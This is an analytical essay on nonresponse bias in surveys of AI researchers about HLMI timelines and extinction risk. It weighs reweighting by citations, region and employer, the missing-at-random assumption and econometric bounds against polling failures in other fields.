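Region is the trait most clearly related to opinion. In 2016, responders who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. China and the United States had the most responders, and their medians were 28 and 76 years. After adjusting for citations, seniority and gender, North Americans still expected HLMI to take nearly three times as long as Asians did, and Europeans about 1.7 times as long.

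As

ians and North Americans differed much less about nearer events. They expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in 10.2 and 10.6 years respectively, but full automation of labour in 104 and 169 years. A shortage of Asian responders therefore matters mainly for distant forecasts.

Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in 2019. They write that people who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than people who had studied in North America. But the coefficient in their demographic model is −0.472 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to 38% shorter. The 49% may come from reading the −0.495 in a fuller model directly as a percentage. They ask anyone citing these results to mention that none of the significant results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The 2019 result is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the surveys before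 and after it.

In 2023, responders who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. By the earlier estimates, they made up 39% of responders and about 46% of everyone invited. Weighting them at 46% would make the forecast about nine months earlier (0.07 × 11 years). The same calculation for 2016 gives at most two years, because the gap in opinion was larger, although the shortage of responders who had studied in Asia was slightly smaller. These figures are approximate because aggregate dates are not simple averages. Question wording had a far larger effect. In 2023, people who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 17 years for people who gave years for fixed probabilities.

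The median estimate for human extinction was 10% among responders who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. AI Impacts concludes that an unbiased survey would find AI "to be sooner and more risky", so this bias is the opposite of the one critics suspect. The argument is sound for the extinction questions, provided that the lower response rate applies to people who studied in Asia, not just those who live there now.

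The difference between 5% and 10% may exaggerate the disagreement, though, because round numbers can make a small gap look large as well as hide a big one. The survey gave each participant one of three extinction questions at random. Of the 1,321 people who answered the one about extinction from future AI advances, 47% gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. Of the 661 who answered the one about extinction caused by an inability to control AI, 51% gave at least 10%, and the median was 10%. A four-point difference in the share giving at least 10% doubled the median, so Asian responders may have been only slightly more worried than the others.

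They were also more optimistic on the broader question about HLMI's long-run effects, as the median probabilities show:

| Studied in | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

Correcting for the underrepresentation of Asian researchers would slightly raise the answers about extinction, but it would also make the overall outlook somewhat more positive. The published medians don't show whether the correction would raise or lower the headline figure, the probability of an extremely bad outcome.

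### What if every correction went the same way?

The corrections so far are small and go in different directions. A stricter test is to choose assumptions for every trait that make the correction lower the reported concern. The table applies this test to the percentage of responders who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance (57.8%).

| Underrepresented group | Unfavourable assumption | Change in points |
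|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more citations | Only 48% of them gave at least 5%, the bottom of the margin of error | −1.2 |
| 20 or more years in the field | They were 5% of responders but 10% of everyone invited | −0.5 |
| Industry | Only half of them gave at least 5%, the lowest share their median allows | −1.2 |
| Women | They were 30 points less likely than men to give at least 5% | −0.9 |
| Studied in Asia | Only half of them gave at least 5%, the lowest share their median allows | −0.9 |
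| **Total** | | **−4.7** |

The corrected share is about 53%, which is still more than half, so the median stays at 5%. Adding the corrections is crude because the groups overlap and some researchers are counted more than once, but the differences would have to be considerably larger to bring the median below 5%.

All of these corrections assume that responders in each group have, on average, the same opinions as nonresponders in that group. Restoring highly cited authors to their full share means counting each one who answered as about 1.45 people (1 / 0.69). If they answered because they were unusually worried about AI, giving their opinions extra weight could make the corrected result less accurate than the published one.

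## What does balance on these traits show about attitudes toward AI risk?

Balance on citations, employer or career stage shows very little about attitudes toward AI risk, because these traits barely predict those attitudes. Responders and nonresponders could match on all of these traits and still disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. For the same reason, the imbalances that the survey teams found bias the results on AI risk very little.

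### Missing at random, given the traits

Counting each highly cited responder as 1.45 people gives the right answer only if the highly cited authors who answered think like those who didn't. Statisticians call this kind of assumption "missing at random". Rubin (1976) used the term in *Inference and Missing Data*, which sets out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes missing data.

The name "missing at random" is confusing, because answers can be missing at random even if some groups respond far less often than others. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* that the missing and recorded values may differ systematically, as long as other recorded facts fully account for the difference. Values are missing *completely* at random if they are a random subset of all values. Answers are missing not at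 random if they affect whether people respond, even among people with the same recorded traits.

| Answers are missing | Example | Does weighting by traits remove the bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | Everyone is equally likely to respond | There is no bias to remove |
| At random, given the traits | Students respond more often than professors, but worry about AI makes no difference within either group | Yes |
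| Not at random | Worried professors respond more often than unworried professors | No |

Thomas Dietterich refused the 2023 survey because of the perspective behind its questions. If many people did the same, answers are missing not at random. Margaret Mitchell's reason was a general dislike of unsolicited requests. That is compatible with answers missing at random, as long as people who ignore such requests think like other researchers with the same traits.

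The gaps in citations and employer between responders and nonresponders show that answers are not missing completely at random. Comparing traits can't test whether answers are missing at random given those traits, because that depends on what the nonresponders would have said. *Diagnosing missing always at random in multivariate data* (2017) notes that nobody can refute the missing-at-random assumption from the observed data alone.

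*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes a partial exception, in which a closely related version of the assumption can be tested when at least two variables have missing values. The test can refute that version but not confirm it. It also needs people who answered one question and skipped another. The 2023 nonresponders answered no questions, so the test could reveal a problem with skipped questions but not with people who ignored the survey.

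### How 38% could mean 23% or 55%

In 2023, 38% of responders gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. A hypothetical list of 1,000 people shows how little balance on these traits would help us estimate the true share. On this list, 30% of "worried" people, meaning those who would give at least a 10% chance, work in industry, as do 30% of "unworried" people.

| | Worried people half as likely to answer | Equally likely | Twice as likely |
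|---|---|---|---|
| Worried people invited | 551 | 380 | 235 |
| Response rate of worried people | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| Response rate of everyone else | 21% | 15% | 12% |
| People who answered | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Worried people who answered | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Industry share of responders | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Industry share of nonresponders | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| **True share worried** | **55%** | **38%** | **23%** |

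In all three cases, the survey team would see a 15% response rate, 38% of responders worried, and perfect balance on employer. Looking up every nonresponder instead of a sample wouldn't help, and neither would weighting by employer, because every weight would be 1. The same would happen with any other trait that was equally common among worried and unworried people.

For any share s of responders who hold an opinion, if people with that opinion are k times as likely to answer as everyone else, then:

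**true share = s / (s + k × (1 − s))**

The value of k has to come from outside the survey. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) states the general result that when data are missing not at random, the observed data can't identify the quantities of interest without further assumptions. The reason, according to *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018), is that the data needed to check a model of the missing answers are also missing.

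By the same formula, the median among everyone invited would be below 5% if people who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more were more than about 1.4 times as likely to answer the survey as everyone else.

A survey team that can't determine k can still report how the results change with it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) sets out a procedure for a related problem, in which researchers have measured a characteristic of their participants but don't know how common it is in the population. They assume a population average, recalculate the weights and see how much the estimate changes. Years in the field is one such characteristic, and the earlier assumption that veterans were 5% of responders but 10% of everyone invited is a simple version of this procedure. If researchers haven't measured the characteristic at all, they have to assume two numbers instead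 of one.

### How much would a gap in attitude show up in a trait?

Real traits are not completely unrelated to attitudes, so a gap in attitude should leave some trace in them. The size of the trace depends on the correlation between the trait and the attitude, written ρ (rho). If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages and the relationship is a straight line, then:

trait = ρ × attitude + remainder

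The remainder is the part of the trait that has nothing to do with the attitude. Suppose that people decide whether to answer on the basis of their attitude alone. The remainder then has the same average among responders and nonresponders, so it cancels when we subtract one group's mean from the other's:

**gap in trait = ρ × gap in attitude**

The 2023 lookup had an 80% chance of detecting a trait gap of 0.19 standard deviations. If ρ is 0.1, the gap in attitude would have to be 1.9 standard deviations to produce a trait gap that large. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average responder would then be more worried than 97% of nonresponders, a far larger difference than the critics have in mind.

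A more realistic gap in worry would almost certainly go unnoticed. If worried researchers were twice as likely to answer, 38% of responders and 21% of nonresponders would be worried, a standardised difference of about 0.38. With ρ at 0.1, this would produce a standardised trait gap of about 0.04, or about two percentage points for a trait that half of all researchers have.

| Correlation between trait and attitude (ρ) | Attitude gap that the 2023 lookup would detect 80% of the time | Chance of a significant trait gap if worried people were twice as likely to answer |
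|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 82% |

Two identical groups would also show a significant gap 5% of the time, so the 9% is barely better than a false alarm.

The correlation between citations and concern about risk may be even lower than 0.1. The 2023 answers imply a correlation of about 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.1, between having at least 1,000 citations and giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

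Combining several traits can make smaller attitude gaps detectable. Five uncorrelated traits that each had a ρ of 0.1 would form an index with a correlation of 0.22 with the attitude (the square root of 5 × 0.01), and the lookup could then detect an attitude gap as small as about 0.85. But citations, career stage and employer are correlated with one another, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Weak links work in both directions

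Conversely, if the trait alone determines who answers, the gap in attitude is ρ times the gap in the trait. The standardised gap in citations was about 0.3 in 2019 and probably similar in 2023. With ρ at 0.1, that implies an attitude gap of 0.03 if citations alone determined who answered, but 3 if attitude alone did. A gap of 3 is absurdly large, so the shortage of highly cited authors among responders must come almost entirely from something other than worry about AI, such as a lack of time.

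If these traits are only weakly linked to attitudes toward AI risk, an imbalance between responders and nonresponders does little harm, but balance is also almost no evidence that the two groups have similar attitudes. Survey teams can't use the weak link to dismiss imbalances and then cite balance on the same traits as reassurance about attitudes.

Grace and colleagues argue that the similarity of answers about human extinction across questions and surveys, between academia and industry, and across regions appears to be "robust evidence" that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk. The similarity between groups is good evidence that having the wrong mix of employers or regions would not change the result much, but it is little evidence of what people in those groups who did not answer think. If anything, it makes employer a worse check on attitudes, because a trait that is unrelated to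 opinion among responders probably wouldn't reveal a difference in opinion between responders and nonresponders.

Balance on region is better evidence about timeline forecasts than balance on citations is about risk, because region is the trait most clearly related to forecasts of HLMI. In 2016, the share who had studied in Asia was 0.08 standard deviations lower among responders than among nonresponders (standard error 0.07). If the correlation between region and timelines is 0.3, and people decided whether to respond based only on their timelines, then responders' timelines could have been anywhere from about 0.7 standard deviations longer than nonresponders' to 0.2 shorter. This range is wide, but it excludes a survey dominated by people who expected HLMI unusually soon.

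But the assumption that only timelines mattered is doubtful. In 2023, the payment service could not pay participants in some countries, and the invitation warned that in some places only a charitable donation would be available. If this discouraged people in parts of Asia, it would have created a regional gap unrelated to opinion. Such effects can also hide a difference in attitude. If people who expect HLMI soon are keener to answer but payment problems put off researchers in Asia, the two effects could cancel and leave the groups balanced on region.

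### Can known differences put a limit on unknown ones?

Economists have a more optimistic way to read such comparisons. In *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*, Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005) asked whether Catholic high schools in the United States improve children's education or just enrol children who would have done well anyway. They had data on family background, earlier test scores and behaviour, but not on everything that affects how well children do. They therefore used the strength of selection on the characteristics they could observe as a guide to selection on the rest.

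The strictest version assumes that the two kinds of selection are equal, meaning that attending a Catholic school has the same relationship with the part of the outcome that observed characteristics predict as with the part they don't. Under this assumption, the estimated effect on high school graduation fell from 8 percentage points to 5. For selection to explain the whole effect, selection on unobserved characteristics would have to be 3.55 times as strong as selection on observed ones, which Altonji and colleagues considered highly unlikely. The effect on college attendance was less secure, falling from 15 points to 2 or 3.

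The same reasoning can apply to a survey, with answering in place of attending a Catholic school and attitude toward AI in place of graduation. If selection on the known traits equals selection on everything else, then balance on the traits implies balance on attitudes. With a single trait, this is the ρ relation again, because when people decide whether to answer based on an attitude, they select equally on the part of it that the trait predicts and the part it doesn't.

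Even with this assumption, the comparison is too imprecise to be reassuring. The standard error of a trait gap in 2023 was 0.066, which becomes 0.66 for the attitude gap when divided by a ρ of 0.1. A perfectly balanced trait would still be consistent with an attitude gap of up to 1.3 standard deviations in either direction.

Equal selection also requires strong conditions. Altonji and colleagues assume that the observed characteristics are a random draw from everything that affects the outcome, that there are many observed and unobserved characteristics, none of which dominates, and that the two sets are related in a particular way. They say the random draw is "not to be taken literally", but argue that their data covered most of the factors that earlier research had linked to educational attainment.

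Citations and employer do not meet these conditions well. The survey teams collected data from web pages, which mostly describe researchers' careers. Researchers' views on AI risk probably depend more on their temperament, their colleagues and the arguments they have read. The 2023 lookup also covered only five traits, and one unobserved characteristic, such as irritation with talk of extinction, could be the main influence on both whether researchers respond and how they answer.

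Altonji and colleagues give three reasons to expect unobserved selection to be weaker than observed selection, and only one clearly applies to these surveys:

- Researchers often choose control variables to reduce bias. The survey teams' choice was limited to facts they could find online, and those facts barely predict opinions about risk.
- Events during high school affect graduation but can't affect the earlier choice of school. The 2023 survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so nearly everything that shaped a participant's opinions happened before the decision to answer.
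- Some of the variation in test scores is luck on the day. This does apply, because many participants guess or round their probabilities, and that noise presumably has nothing to do with who answers.

Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, extends the method and addresses a common mistake. Economists often add control variables, find that the result hardly changes, and conclude that unmeasured variables wouldn't change it either. Oster's 2016 draft uses an example to show why this can fail. In the example, ability influences both education and wages, but education has no effect on wages. Ability has two components, one of which varies much more between people than the other. A researcher who measures only the less variable component will find that adding it barely changes the estimated effect of education, because that component explains little of the variation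 in wages.

Weighting the 2023 survey by citations is a similar case. The weights change the share who gave at least 5% by about 0.14 points, but citations explain at most around 1% of the variation in that answer. Oster's remedy is to scale the change by how much of the outcome the controls explain, which requires assuming how much a complete set of controls would explain. For a citation gap of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.1, equal selection gives an attitude gap of 3 standard deviations if a complete set would explain everything. The gap is about 0.04 standard deviations under Oster's suggested limit, which caps what a complete set would explain at 1.3 times what the observed controls explain.

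The factor of 1.3 is the value at which at least 90% of the results in a sample of randomised economics studies would survive the adjustment. There is no reason it should hold for opinions about AI, where it would mean that a complete set of controls explained only 1.3% of the variation.

Oster also tested the method on education and wage data constructed to have a known true effect. When some controls were hidden, the method's bounds contained the true effect in 89% of cases, compared with 62% for ordinary confidence intervals. This is encouraging for economics, but the hidden controls were chosen at random from a set that included good predictors of wages. Oster suggests that the method might do even better in practice because researchers usually include the most important controls first, but the AI survey teams had no important controls to include.

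Oster's delta, a widely used measure of robustness, has a further problem. It measures how strong unobserved selection must be, relative to observed selection, to reduce an effect to zero, but Masten and Poirier (2022) show in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* that much weaker unobserved selection can reverse the effect's sign. A survey team could therefore report a large delta as evidence that responders are more worried than nonresponders, even if modest unobserved selection would be enough to reverse that conclusion.

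### Which traits are worth looking up?

*Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* (Little and Vartivarian, 2005) examines which background traits help to correct for nonresponse. The table summarizes what it found weighting by a trait achieves, with examples added from the AI surveys.

| Trait's link to answering | Trait's link to opinion | Effect on bias | Effect on random error | Example |
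|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | None | None | Handedness, presumably |
| Strong | Weak | None | Increases it | Citations and risk, 2023 |
| Weak | Strong | None | Reduces it | Region and HLMI dates, 2016 |
| Strong | Strong | Reduces it | Reduces it | None of the traits looked up, for risk |

Weighting by citations would make the risk estimate slightly less precise. If authors with at least 1,000 citations made up 30% of the 2023 invitation list, the weighting would correct the estimate by 0.14 points, but the unequal weights would increase its variance by about 5%, which is like losing around 140 of the 2,778 responders.

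Little and Vartivarian conclude that the most important thing is how well a trait predicts the survey answers, and that how well it predicts who responds is useful but secondary. The AI survey teams had good reason to look up citations and employer, since critics suspected that busy or senior people would not respond. But a check on risk attitudes requires traits that predict those attitudes, and a researcher's specialty or a public statement about AI risk would probably predict them better than a citation count.

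Even well-chosen weights can fail if responders differ from nonresponders with the same traits. Little and Vartivarian point out that weighting can then move an estimate further from the truth. *How Social Processes Distort Measurement* (Abraham, Helms and Presser, 2009) found such a difference within demographic groups in a survey of volunteering, so standard weighting could not correct the resulting bias.

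### Younger, more academic and more worried?

In January 2024, readers debated these questions in the comments on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results. A commenter called lilly argued that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about risk, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently. The commenter also guessed that responders earned less than nonresponders, and so were probably younger and more likely to work in academia.

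The trait comparisons show that the guess about age and employer was largely right. The teams published no data on income, but the other differences make lilly's guess about it plausible.

The conclusion about risk does not follow from these traits, because correcting for employer and seniority would barely change the reported opinions. The traits do show that some kinds of people answer more readily than others. That makes it harder to assume that opinion has no influence on who answers, but it doesn't show the size or direction of that influence. The trait comparison can neither support nor refute lilly's other argument, that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey, because that argument is directly about attitudes.

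Grace replied that the invitation had not described the topic that specifically, and asked why lilly's impression of researchers' views should be less biased than the survey. lilly said the impression came from conversations with two computer science professors. Two people's impressions of their colleagues are weak evidence, and a professor's friends are not a random sample either. lilly had also suggested inviting fewer people and paying them more, perhaps $100 each. Grace said the team had tried offering $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate", but lilly found this hard to believe.

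Roughly 40% of responders gave at least a 10% chance. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that the true share would be about 20% if worried people were three times as likely to answer, but considered so large an effect implausible because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. Christiano noted that the largest measured differences, such as the one between academia and industry, were about 1.5-fold, and took this as a reasonable guess for attitudes too. The true share could then be 30% or 50%, depending on whether worried people were more or less likely to answer.

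This is a better use of the trait comparison than treating balance as reassurance, because it uses the measured gaps only as examples of how strongly personal characteristics tend to affect response and doesn't assume that they reveal attitudes. But a ratio of 1.5 is slightly low, since everyone else was about 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to answer as industry researchers or highly cited authors. At 1.8, the published 38% could correspond to a true share of 25% or 52%, depending on which group was more likely to answer.

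Christiano also argued that even a twofold effect would create a "piranha problem". The name comes from the idea that an outcome can't have many large, independent causes, because their effects would interfere with one another, like piranhas in a small tank. A twofold effect may be unlikely, but this argument doesn't rule it out. If worried people were twice as likely to answer and made up 23% of those invited, worry would account for only about 2% of the variation in who answered (a correlation of 0.14), leaving plenty of room for other causes of that size.

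Christiano's guess of a 1.5-fold difference is also just above the 1.4-fold difference that would bring the headline median below 5% if the more worried researchers were keener to answer. If they were less keen, the median would stay at 5% or rise.

Another commenter, Joshua Blake, wanted the team to correct for response bias, for example by weighting, but expected the effects to be mostly small. He is probably right about weighting, but small corrections would not show that the bias itself is small.

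Christiano added that nonresponse interferes less with comparisons between questions or between years, which is true if the same kinds of people answer each time. The share of responders who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If worried researchers had become a third less likely to answer relative to other researchers, that alone would explain the drop.

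## Have surveys in other fields matched on background traits and still missed on attitudes?

Yes. A 2012 telephone survey was weighted to match the US population demographically, but its respondents reported volunteering at twice the rate found in a government survey with a far higher response rate. The 2020 US election polls overstated Joe Biden's lead, and demographics don't explain the error. Yet telephone surveys that reach fewer than one household in ten have measured party loyalty and most political opinions well. Surveys seem to fail when what they measure is also a reason to take part in them.

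### People who volunteer also answer surveys

Abraham and colleagues knew how nonresponders had answered in their study of volunteering, because everyone in it had already taken part in the Current Population Survey (CPS), a US government survey that asks about volunteering. Some of these people then completed an additional survey, and others didn't. According to *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys* (Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, 2017), the estimated rate of volunteering depended heavily on who took part the second time. Question wording can't explain this, because both groups had answered the same CPS question. Demographic weighting couldn't remove the gap either.

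Abraham and colleagues suggest that answering a survey is partly an act of altruism, so people who do unpaid work for others are also more willing to spend 20 minutes answering a stranger's questions by phone.

The resulting error can be large in ordinary polls. In Pew Research Center's *Survey Comparisons and Benchmarks* (2012), 55% of people in a standard telephone survey said they had volunteered in the past year, compared with 27% in the Current Population Survey (CPS). By 2016, Keeter and colleagues at Pew found that 46% of telephone participants said they had worked with neighbours to solve a problem, compared with 8% in the CPS. The questions were nearly identical but came after different earlier questions, so nonresponse may not account for the whole difference.

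A survey's topic could make this worse. *Getting it Right* (2018) found that a Danish panel overstated volunteering because of who dropped out. It warned that surveys mainly about voluntary work could be even more biased, since volunteers find the subject more interesting.

The survey's large error on volunteering had little effect on its results for most other questions. When Pew Research Center reweighted its 2012 survey to contain the right share of volunteers, the share of people who were Republican or leaned Republican fell from 41% to 39%, and support for a smaller government fell from 52% to 49%.

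### Vaccination and votes

Health authorities count vaccinations, so researchers could check survey estimates against the official counts. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examines two very large surveys, a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overstated the share of adults with a first COVID-19 dose by 17 percentage points and Household Pulse by 14.

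Household Pulse is the more useful example because the Census Bureau weighted it by education and race, and the Facebook team did not weight its survey by either. Household Pulse's 14-point error is the total from nonresponse, people the survey could not reach, and any inaccurate answers. A much smaller survey by Axios and Ipsos did well, so it was possible to ask about vaccination without a large error.

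Election results provide another check. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for US pollsters, commissioned a review of the 2020 polls. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) found that national polls in the final two weeks overstated Biden's margin over Trump by an average of 3.9 points, and state polls by 4.3.

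Pollsters had blamed some of the errors of 2016 on a failure to weight by education, but in 2020, 92% of the late state polls that described their weighting had adjusted for it. When Clinton and colleagues reweighted some of the 2020 polls to match the actual result, the demographic mix barely changed, but they had to give more weight to Republicans or people who had voted for Trump in 2016. Even weighting to a reasonable target for party and past vote did not fully correct the 2020 error.

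One explanation is that the Republicans who answered were more likely to vote for Democrats than the Republicans who didn't. Trump had called polls "fake", which could have made refusing to answer them a political act. Clinton and colleagues consider this explanation reasonable but say they can't test it without knowing how the nonresponders voted. They still conclude that nonresponse caused at least some of the error.

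*Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average error on the margin fell from 5.3 points in 2020 to 3.3 in 2024. Polls still overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points, the third presidential election in a row with an error in that direction. There was almost no such error in the 2018 and 2022 midterms. A group's willingness to answer can evidently change from one election to the next, which is another reason not to rely on a 2016 comparison of AI researchers for a survey in 2022.

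Pasek and colleagues also found that weighting by people's 2020 vote could reduce errors considerably if pollsters did it well. Past vote is useful because most people vote the same way again.

### When extra effort barely changed the answers

Pew Research Center has repeatedly tested whether people reluctant to take surveys hold different opinions. Its report *Polls Face Growing Resistance, But Still Representative* describes a 2003 experiment in which interviewers asked two samples the same questions. They interviewed 1,000 people from the first sample in five days, for a response rate of 27%, and 1,089 from the second in nearly five months, for a rate of 51%. Across more than 90 measures, the median difference between the samples was under two percentage points. Chance alone would produce a median difference of about 1.5 points between samples of this size, for answers near 50%.

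Pew Research Center found some exceptions. The quick survey had more Republicans (32% against 26%), more people who said they had voted in 2002 (56% against 48%) and slightly more who thought most people could be trusted (35% against 31%). But opinions about government, business, poverty and homosexuality hardly differed between the two surveys.

The 2012 study repeated the experiment with lower response rates, 9% for the standard survey and 22% for the intensive one. Their results were within two points of each other on 28 of 40 questions.

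These results offer limited reassurance because the experiments compare people who answer readily with people who answer after a lot of persuasion. People who never answered made up about half of the 2003 intensive sample and 78% of the 2012 one. In 2012, the intensive survey put the volunteering rate at 56% and the standard survey put it at 55%, both about twice the CPS figure. Without the CPS, a reader would have concluded from the agreement between the two telephone surveys that the estimate was sound.

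NORC's *The Undercounted*, which presents five case studies from the research organisation's own survey panel, reports that following up initial nonresponders increased the representation of moderate-to-conservative views. NORC has a commercial interest in showing that its follow-ups are worthwhile, but its finding is a reason not to assume that Pew's result holds for every survey.

Pew's stronger evidence comes from comparing responders with people who never answered. Keeter and colleagues matched cellphone numbers from an August 2016 survey to a commercial database of voters, which gave them records for 630 responders and 7,068 nonresponders. The database classed 54% of each group as Democrats and 35% as Republicans. But 49% of the responders had voted in 2014, compared with 33% of the nonresponders.

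This is close to the comparison that critics of the AI surveys would want, because party predicts political opinions much better than citations predict opinions on AI risk. But only about a quarter of the cellphone numbers matched a single record, and the database partly estimates party loyalty instead of recording it.

It also could not have detected an error like the one in 2020. In a nearly even race, a 3.9-point error in the margin is an error of about two points in each candidate's share. That would happen if Biden voters were only about 8% more likely to answer than Trump voters. A two-point gap between 630 responders and 7,068 nonresponders is about one standard error.

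### Reaching physicians who did not respond

Surveys of professionals can seldom be checked against an election or a government count, but researchers sometimes contact the nonresponders again. In *Surveying End-of-Life Medical Decisions in France*, researchers telephoned a random sample of 1,080 physicians who had not answered the main survey. They spoke to 684, of whom 547 agreed to take part. About 53% of the physicians said they had not answered because they lacked time. Others could not remember the patient who had died (14%) or had trouble finding the medical file (10%), and 6% said they had never known about the survey.

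Most of these reasons seem unrelated to opinions about end-of-life care. But the team had left out physicians who explicitly refused, who were the most likely to object to the subject. Some physicians may also have told the caller they had "no time" out of politeness.

*Non-response in a survey of physicians on end-of-life care for the elderly* (Kühne, Behmann and colleagues, 2011) reports that 40% of 4,727 German physicians completed the questionnaire. Only 364 of the nonresponders, or 13%, explained why they hadn't, and the rest may have had other reasons. Both teams asked physicians why they had not responded, which is easier than getting them to answer the original questions but doesn't reveal their views on the survey's topic.

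Official records can sometimes show people's attitudes directly, though none show what AI researchers think about extinction. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study that used voter registration to identify more than 20,000 US primary care physicians as Republicans or Democrats. The investigators invited 1,529 of them to judge hypothetical patients, some with politically charged issues such as keeping guns in a home with small children, and 306 took part. Because the investigators knew every invited physician's party, they could check whether Republicans or Democrats were more likely to respond.

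### Is the answer itself a reason to take part?

The size of the selection needed to produce each error can be worked out from the published figures. Rearranging the earlier formula gives k, a group's chance of ending up in the survey relative to everyone else's, from its share of the survey (s) and its true share (t):

**k = [s / (1 − s)] / [t / (1 − t)]**

The table assumes that all of the error came from who took part. Where pollsters weighted their data, k describes the selection that remained afterwards.

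| What the survey measured | Survey | Benchmark | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with neighbours on a problem, 2016 | 46% | 8% | 9.8 |
| Volunteered in the past year, 2012 | 55% | 27% | 3.3 |
| Contacted a public official, 2016 | 25% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Voted in 2014 (voter records) | 49% | 34% | 1.8 |
| Had a first vaccine dose, Household Pulse, 2021 | 14 points too high | – | At least 1.75 |
| Supported Biden, 2020 | About 2 points too high | – | 1.08 |
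| Registered as a Democrat (voter records) | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |

A tenfold difference for working with neighbours is hard to believe, and it was probably due in part to question order or to people remembering doing more than they did. Still, the largest differences are for activities that resemble answering a survey, in that they involve helping strangers or taking part in public life. Being a Democrat gave people little reason to accept or refuse a general telephone poll in 2016.

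The evidence for this pattern is persuasive for volunteering, because Abraham and colleagues could observe who dropped out, but weaker for vaccination. Vaccinated people may trust official requests more, but the size of the error doesn't show that this caused it. There is also a risk of explaining every failure afterwards by finding some reason why the people missed would have avoided the survey. Keeter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that decisions to participate were not strongly related to political attitudes, but in 2020 a weak relationship may have been enough to give the national polls their largest error in 40 years.

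How much selection matters also depends on what the survey needs to show. A k of 1.08 is serious in a close election. In the 2023 AI survey, with the same k, 36% of everyone invited, instead of 38%, would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and the median would stay at 5%. With the k of 3.3 for volunteering, the share would be about 16% and the median would be well below 5%. The median would fall below 5% once k exceeded about 1.4, which is between the values for the 2020 election and for vaccination.

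### Which of these does the AI survey resemble?

In some ways, the 2023 survey resembles the general polls that measured political opinions well. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and few nonresponders opened the survey. The $50 payment also gave people a reason to answer that had nothing to do with their opinions.

But payment doesn't guarantee a representative sample. In its intensive 2012 survey, Pew offered $10 to $20, sent letters and made many more calls, and still found a volunteering rate twice as high as the CPS did.

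A more serious difference comes from the subject of the invitation. A researcher who expects AI to transform the world has more reason to open an email about AI's future than one who finds such predictions pointless, much as volunteers have more reason to answer a survey about voluntary work. This would be more likely to leave out people who expect little to happen than to exaggerate worry, because people who expect a transformation may be unusually hopeful, unusually worried or both.

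Some Trump supporters may have stopped answering polls in the 2020 election. Similarly, AI researchers who dislike the worry about extinction may stop answering these surveys if they come to see them as the project of people who share it. Thomas Dietterich refused for roughly this reason. People who never opened the survey could refuse for this reason only if they recognised it from the email.

These results don't establish the value of k for worry about AI. The telephone polls sampled the general public, while AI Impacts emailed specialists about their own field. Researchers could also measure the errors in volunteering and voting only because they had a CPS figure or an election result to compare with.

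## What evidence bears more directly on the attitudes of nonresponders?

A few findings bear more directly on nonresponders' attitudes than their citations or employers do. The most useful is that, among people who answered in 2016 and were invited again in 2019, those who answered again had been only slightly more pessimistic about AI in 2016 than those who didn't. In 2023, the median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction did not depend on researchers with a special interest in the subject. But these results all come from people who had answered at least one survey. When another team pressed people who had never answered, only three replied.

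### Pressing people who had not answered

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. They invited about 550 people, and 31% answered.

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought human-level AI was unlikely or a confused idea would not respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, openly refused, replying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To learn what other nonresponders thought, Müller and Bostrom randomly chose 28 of them and urged them by personal email to respond. Eleven had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 17 were highly cited authors. One of the 11 and two of the 17 answered.

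The next table compares their dates with those of the people who answered at once. HLMI here means machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a weaker definition than AI Impacts'. Müller and Bostrom published only the differences from each group's mean and median, so the last column is calculated from those differences.

| Group | Chance of HLMI | Group's median | Group's mean | Late answers |
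|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited authors | 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 2015 (average of two) |
| Most cited authors | 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 2025 |
| Most cited authors | 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 2030 |
| Philosophy conference | 10% | 2023 | 2043 | 2031 (one person) |
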